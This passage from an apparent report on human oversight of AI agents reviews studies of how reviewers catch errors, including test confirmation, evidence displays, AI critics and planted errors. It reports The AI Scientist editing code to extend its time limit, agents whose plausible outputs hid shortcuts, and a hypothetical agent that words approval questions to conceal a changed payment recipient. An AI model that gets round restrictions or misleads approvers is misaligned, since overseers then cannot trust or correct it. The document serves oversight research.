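In science, a plausible final result may not be enough for a reviewer to accept the work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's Data & Society report, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can complete well-defined tasks in a way that scientists would accept. These are ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results.

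In several cases, an agent seemed to have completed the task, but closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. For example, if rows in a data file have shifted so that each measurement is paired with the wrong sample, the agent can still produce a normal-looking plot. A reviewer would have to compare the data with their source to find the error.

Passi and Singh distinguish an agent's way of reaching a result from a scientific method, which other researchers can examine and repeat. A paper may say only that its authors "removed outliers", but someone had to decide which measurements were errors and how much variation to accept. An agent making those decisions relies on the same kind of assumptions that reviewers missed in the aquarium task. In science, such assumptions can determine whether a result counts as evidence.

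The report also describes an incident during tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. The resulting data might have been accurate, so a reviewer who checked only the data would not have known that the system had tried to get around a restriction.

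The report describes individual cases from the laboratory and doesn't count how many errors the team found or missed, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. The team also had advantages that most reviewers lack. It designed the tasks, set the criteria for success in advance and could run the same task repeatedly with different agents. Its members examined outputs, traces and logs as part of their research, whereas a scientist using an agent to finish an analysis may have to fit the checking around other work.

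Passi and Singh therefore place much of the responsibility on employers. They warn that reviewers may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. They recommend that organizations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, expertise and authority to act on what they find, and that organizations require access to the relevant records when something goes wrong.

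## Which changes to review have raised error detection

Some changes to review seem to help people catch more errors, such as the feedback in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues and the paths drawn on large mazes. Several other changes have also helped, but mostly with short pieces of code or single questions, so it is less certain how much they would help someone reviewing an agent's run.

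### Tests that the reviewer confirms or rejects

Many reviews in the programming study failed because the participant never thought of the right test. Software can propose the test instead and ask the person only whether the test's result is right. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with a system called TiCoder in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a function and several tests, then runs every test on every version. It first shows the person the test that divides the versions most evenly. To score a test, it counts the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If four versions pass and six fail, the score is 4/6, and either answer from the person eliminates at least four versions. A test that all ten versions pass scores 0 because it can't separate them.

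One task called for a function that accepts two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. If TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc" and the person says no, TiCoder discards every version of the function that accepts three groups.

In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks. Each task had five versions of a function, four of them faulty, and participants had to pick the correct version or say that none was correct. For one task, they simply saw all five versions. For another, they first saw two tests and said whether each should pass. For the third, they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs. The software then discarded the versions that contradicted their answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

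| Measure | No tests | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Confirming or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct choices (p = 0.001). The smaller gain from supplying outputs was not statistically significant. Participants reported a significantly lower workload with either kind of test, but the differences in time and confidence were not significant. 84% of 15 people is not a whole number, so the averages may leave out some attempts or include a statistical adjustment.

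Having fewer versions to choose from explains only a little of the gain. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five versions, 25% with four, and 33% with three. The tests also gave participants worked examples of what the function should do. Without them, one participant had trouble understanding "increasing contiguous subsequence" and had to make up an example to ask about it.

Supplying outputs was harder because participants had to work out the right answer. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer agreed with it. Half of those who had to supply the answer said 3, a mistake that makes TiCoder discard the correct version of the function. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if they had been shown it. In another task,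 however, both proposed results were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

These participants did much better than those in Kaufman and colleagues' study, who caught only 49% of incorrect assertions. A likely reason is that a test has only one input, for which a person can work out the correct result, whereas an assertion states a general rule. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

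TiCoder may not reveal a silent error that every version of the code shares. For example, if every version of a billing function ignores refunds, a test with a refund gives the same result for all of them and scores 0, so the person may never see that test. The study avoided this problem because the researchers made sure each test would expose one or two of the faulty versions. It also used single functions, each with a correct version available, and didn't report false alarms separately.

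*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies executable checks to whole agent runs. Its system extracts the claims from a finished run, turns them into checks, runs the checks and keeps the evidence. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, its verdicts were more accurate than those of the best alternative tested, a language model that only assigns a score. In one case, the system produced a runnable counterexample to a solution that the benchmark had accepted. A counterexample could help a reviewer much as failing tests helped the students in the study by Pădurean and colleagues. But the reported gains are in the system's own verdicts, and it is not yet known how many more errors people would catch with its help.

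### Quicker access to independent evidence

The interface in *HANSEL* helps people check an agent's answer against the web pages it came from. A language model picks out the pages the agent relied on. The software reopens them live, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location on the page and change it there, without repeating the whole search.

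This saves a lot of reading because, in 96 recorded runs, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages and only 2.2 contained evidence for the answer. The software found 86% of those evidence pages and left out the rest.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers from real runs, four of which were wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary display with the answer, source links and a list of steps. They had five minutes per task to submit the right answer themselves. This is a stricter measure than the detection rate, because someone who noticed the error but couldn't find the right answer would fail.

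When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 cases with the ordinary display (60.7%) and 19 of 28 with HANSEL (67.9%). A rough 95% interval for the difference, ignoring that each person did several tasks, runs from 18 percentage points worse with HANSEL to 32 points better. As in the Magentic-UI comparison, the result is too uncertain to tell whether detection improved.

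HANSEL's time saving is much better established than the one in the Magentic-UI study. Participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, a significant difference, and they rated HANSEL as less effort. They often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser when using the ordinary display, but completed half of their correct reviews with HANSEL without leaving the interface.

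Participants' confidence also rose significantly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. They rated HANSEL higher for helping them identify problems (4.00 out of 5, against 2.57), even though they corrected only two more wrong answers with it. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, which resembles the "reasonable process" justification in the Magentic-UI experiments.

Displaying evidence can also help reviewers notice when it is missing. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum, one agent named a bar without using any page as evidence, noting that it was answering from "domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, which should make a reviewer suspicious. The Specification design's list of assumptions served a similar purpose.

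*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) extends this idea to coding and data analysis. Its software draws a graph that links each of the agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one example, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, and added a safeguard and a second test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, but the graph recorded which test covered which behaviour. The graph is close to the kind of display Dissanayake and colleagues recommended.

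The bottom layer of the graph comes directly from the session log. A language model builds the layers above it, including the links between results and the claims they support. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records accessible. They demonstrated the software on two examples but didn't test it with reviewers, so its effect on error detection is unknown.

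### Making people think before they accept

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, leaves the evidence as it is but makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. For example, an interface might delay the AI system's answer or ask people for their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so they might turn these features off if they could. De Jong and colleagues (2025) studied a related design, in which the system gives only part of its explanation and leaves the person to complete it.

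Asking for the person's own answer takes little time if the question is short. For an agent's work, answering could mean doing the whole task, so the interface would have to ask something narrower. For instance, a person could predict what a command will delete before deciding whether to allow it. The person must also be able to answer the question. Asking users to supply a test's output before they see a proposed one is a form of cognitive forcing, but TiCoder's users did better when they only had to judge the proposed output.

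*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, describes a pilot that applies this approach to approval prompts. High school computer science students respond to repeated requests from agents. Some requests hide misbehaviour, such as a changed parameter, a substituted action or a misleading summary. The pilot compares ordinary confirmation with two alternatives, in which students either predict what the action will do or answer questions written by the agent.

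The pilot also tests whether a compromised agent could exploit its own questions. For example, an agent that has secretly changed the recipient of a payment could ask only about the amount. Sabri tracks how much misbehaviour participants catch and how many harmless requests they flag, so the pilot could show whether the questions improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious. The abstract gives no results.

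### A second checker

An AI critic can read every line of an output and suggest specific problems, which many reviewers fail to do. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted.

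The researchers also had people work with CriticGPT. The review form started with CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewer could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors who did not know where each review came from rated these joint reviews as significantly more comprehensive than reviews by people alone, meaning they left out fewer serious problems. The joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The human reviewers mainly helped by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints, though more of these remained than in reviews by people alone.

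CriticGPT also helped people find problems that earlier reviewers had missed. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with its comments, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When people reviewed "flawless" answers again without CriticGPT, the rating fell that far in only 6% of cases. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the first group included only answers in which it had reported a problem, so the gap reflects both its comments and its selection of answers.

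The study used short pieces of code, not large projects or multi-step runs. Later studies give a better idea of what can go wrong when people rely on an AI checker.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of the mistakes the researchers had planted. Someone who relied on its list would spend about one check in six on a mistake that didn't exist, and would never look at the mistakes the checker had missed.

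When an AI checker misses an error, people using it can also do worse than people working without it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in games. When the AI assistant missed a defect, people using it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people without it. Assistant users who also received background knowledge did about as well (35.7%) as people without the assistant. When the assistant reported a defect that wasn't there, accuracy was low in every group.

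A checker can still raise detection overall, even if people catch fewer of the errors it misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that people working alone catch 50% of errors. With a checker, they confirm 90% of the errors it finds but catch only 35% of those it misses. If the checker finds 60% of errors, the two together catch 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 68%. Detection falls below 50% only if the checker finds fewer than about 27% of errors.

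### Errors that several checkers miss

Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Reviewers of an agent's work also have difficulty noticing missing recipes and unstated assumptions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate when several checkers' reports are combined.

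Users can catch some errors that AI critics miss because users know what they wanted. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics check code, charts and final outputs. In 41 of 522 sessions, users found problems that every critic had missed, such as work that was technically correct but did not match what the user had meant. This count excludes errors that users also missed.

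Scientists can also notice results that make no physical sense. In three X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents often found errors by examining code and logs, while the person noticed problems such as a crystal orientation fitted to data without valid peaks. The person's catches accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments. The agents also corrected the person, for example when given the wrong data folder.

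An independent checker may often find what it needs in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate. If an agent takes the student price for the adult price, a critic can find the right one by rereading the page, but it couldn't learn from the trace that the family lives in Washington State.

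### Arguments for both answers

An AI system can argue both for and against an answer instead of pointing out faults. Si and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance on wrong answers but made people less accurate when the system was right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report a broadly similar pattern in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with a language model, then answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion.

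Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their probability estimates were worse, with an average squared error of 0.376, against 0.329 for people who had not read them. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

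*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a clearer benefit. In its experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before an AI debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), and their most confident answers after the debate were more reliable than the rest. This compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, so it doesn't show whether a debate helps more than a good set of sources. A debate about an agent's work would also have to cover many choices instead of one answer.

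### Choosing what to review

Reviewers can also catch more errors in the same time if they spend it on the outputs most likely to be wrong. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewing the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first made reviewers more likely to find a real problem and less likely to encounter an invented one. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI models chose which machine-made labels people should check. On one set of about 50,000 images, 2,805 of the labels GPT-4o picked for checking were correct, compared with 4,866 under random selection, so reviewers spent less of their time on labels that needed no correction.

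Selecting which claims people review can also leave errors out. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a system that compares claims with evidence and returns doubtful ones to the author. It returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem (89%) and 295 of the 900 that were well supported (33%). These figures don't measure what people did with the returned claims.

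If the same rates applied to 1,000 outputs of which only 20 were wrong, the system would select about 339, including 18 of the wrong ones. Reviewers would have a third as many outputs to check, and about 5% of them would be wrong instead of 2%. In an earlier example, reviewers who checked everything caught 30% of these errors, or six. With selective review, they would catch more if they noticed at least seven of the 18 selected errors. This seems achievable, since they would have three times as long for each output.

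No reviewer would see the two errors that the system passed over. A company can limit the damage by sending every high-stakes action, such as a large payment, to a person, however confident the agent is. It can also have people review a random sample of the rest, which would help show how often the system misses an error.

### Planting known errors

Planting known errors in the work shows what share of errors reviewers catch, which ordinary work records can't show. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%. If they also corrected 30 real errors that month, they probably missed about 20 more. With only 20 planted errors, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 39% to 78%, so reviewers may have missed anywhere from about 8 to 47 real errors.

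*EduPanel* (2026) used this method to study how well experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These rates give a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts could partly tell wrong ratings from correct ones but clearly leaned towards accepting ratings. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

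The result therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose to plant. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to write bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, these were harder for people to catch than naturally occurring bugs. A company could base its planted errors on mistakes its agents have made, but it would know only about the ones someone had noticed.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when an agent rarely fails. Airport screening software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the image was a test. If 1,000 outputs contained 20 real errors, planting 20 more would roughly double how often reviewers found something wrong. Telling reviewers about each planted error afterwards would give them feedback and might avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about.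 But *EduPanel* used planted errors to measure detection, not to improve it, so this benefit is speculative. The planted errors would also have to be removed before anyone used the work.

### Which stage of review each change affects

The changes act on different stages of a review, which helps explain why they have such different results.

| Change | Stage it mainly affects | Evidence that people catch more errors |
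|---|---|---|
| Tests to confirm or reject | Choosing a check and recognizing a wrong result | Correct choices rose from 40% to 84% on short functions |
| Live evidence pages | Getting to the evidence | No gain shown on web agents' runs, but faster review |
| Graph linking claims to evidence | Getting to the evidence and seeing gaps in it | Not tested with reviewers |
| Thinking or predicting first | Deciding to check | Less overreliance on AI advice, no results yet for agents' requests |
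| AI critic | Choosing a check | More comprehensive reviews of short code, with more invented faults |
| Selective review | Choosing which outputs to review | Better selection, but no count of errors caught in agents' runs |
| Planted errors | Deciding to check, if they keep people alert | Useful for measurement, no gain shown |

Proposed tests and AI critics have the best results. Both give the reviewer something specific to check, which most of the unsuccessful reviews in the programming study lacked. In the checking model, they make each check more likely to expose an error, while live evidence pages mainly make each check quicker.

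The changes could also work together. A critic might suggest testing a refund, the software could run the test, and the reviewer would only have to judge whether a member still owes $40 after a $40 charge is refunded.
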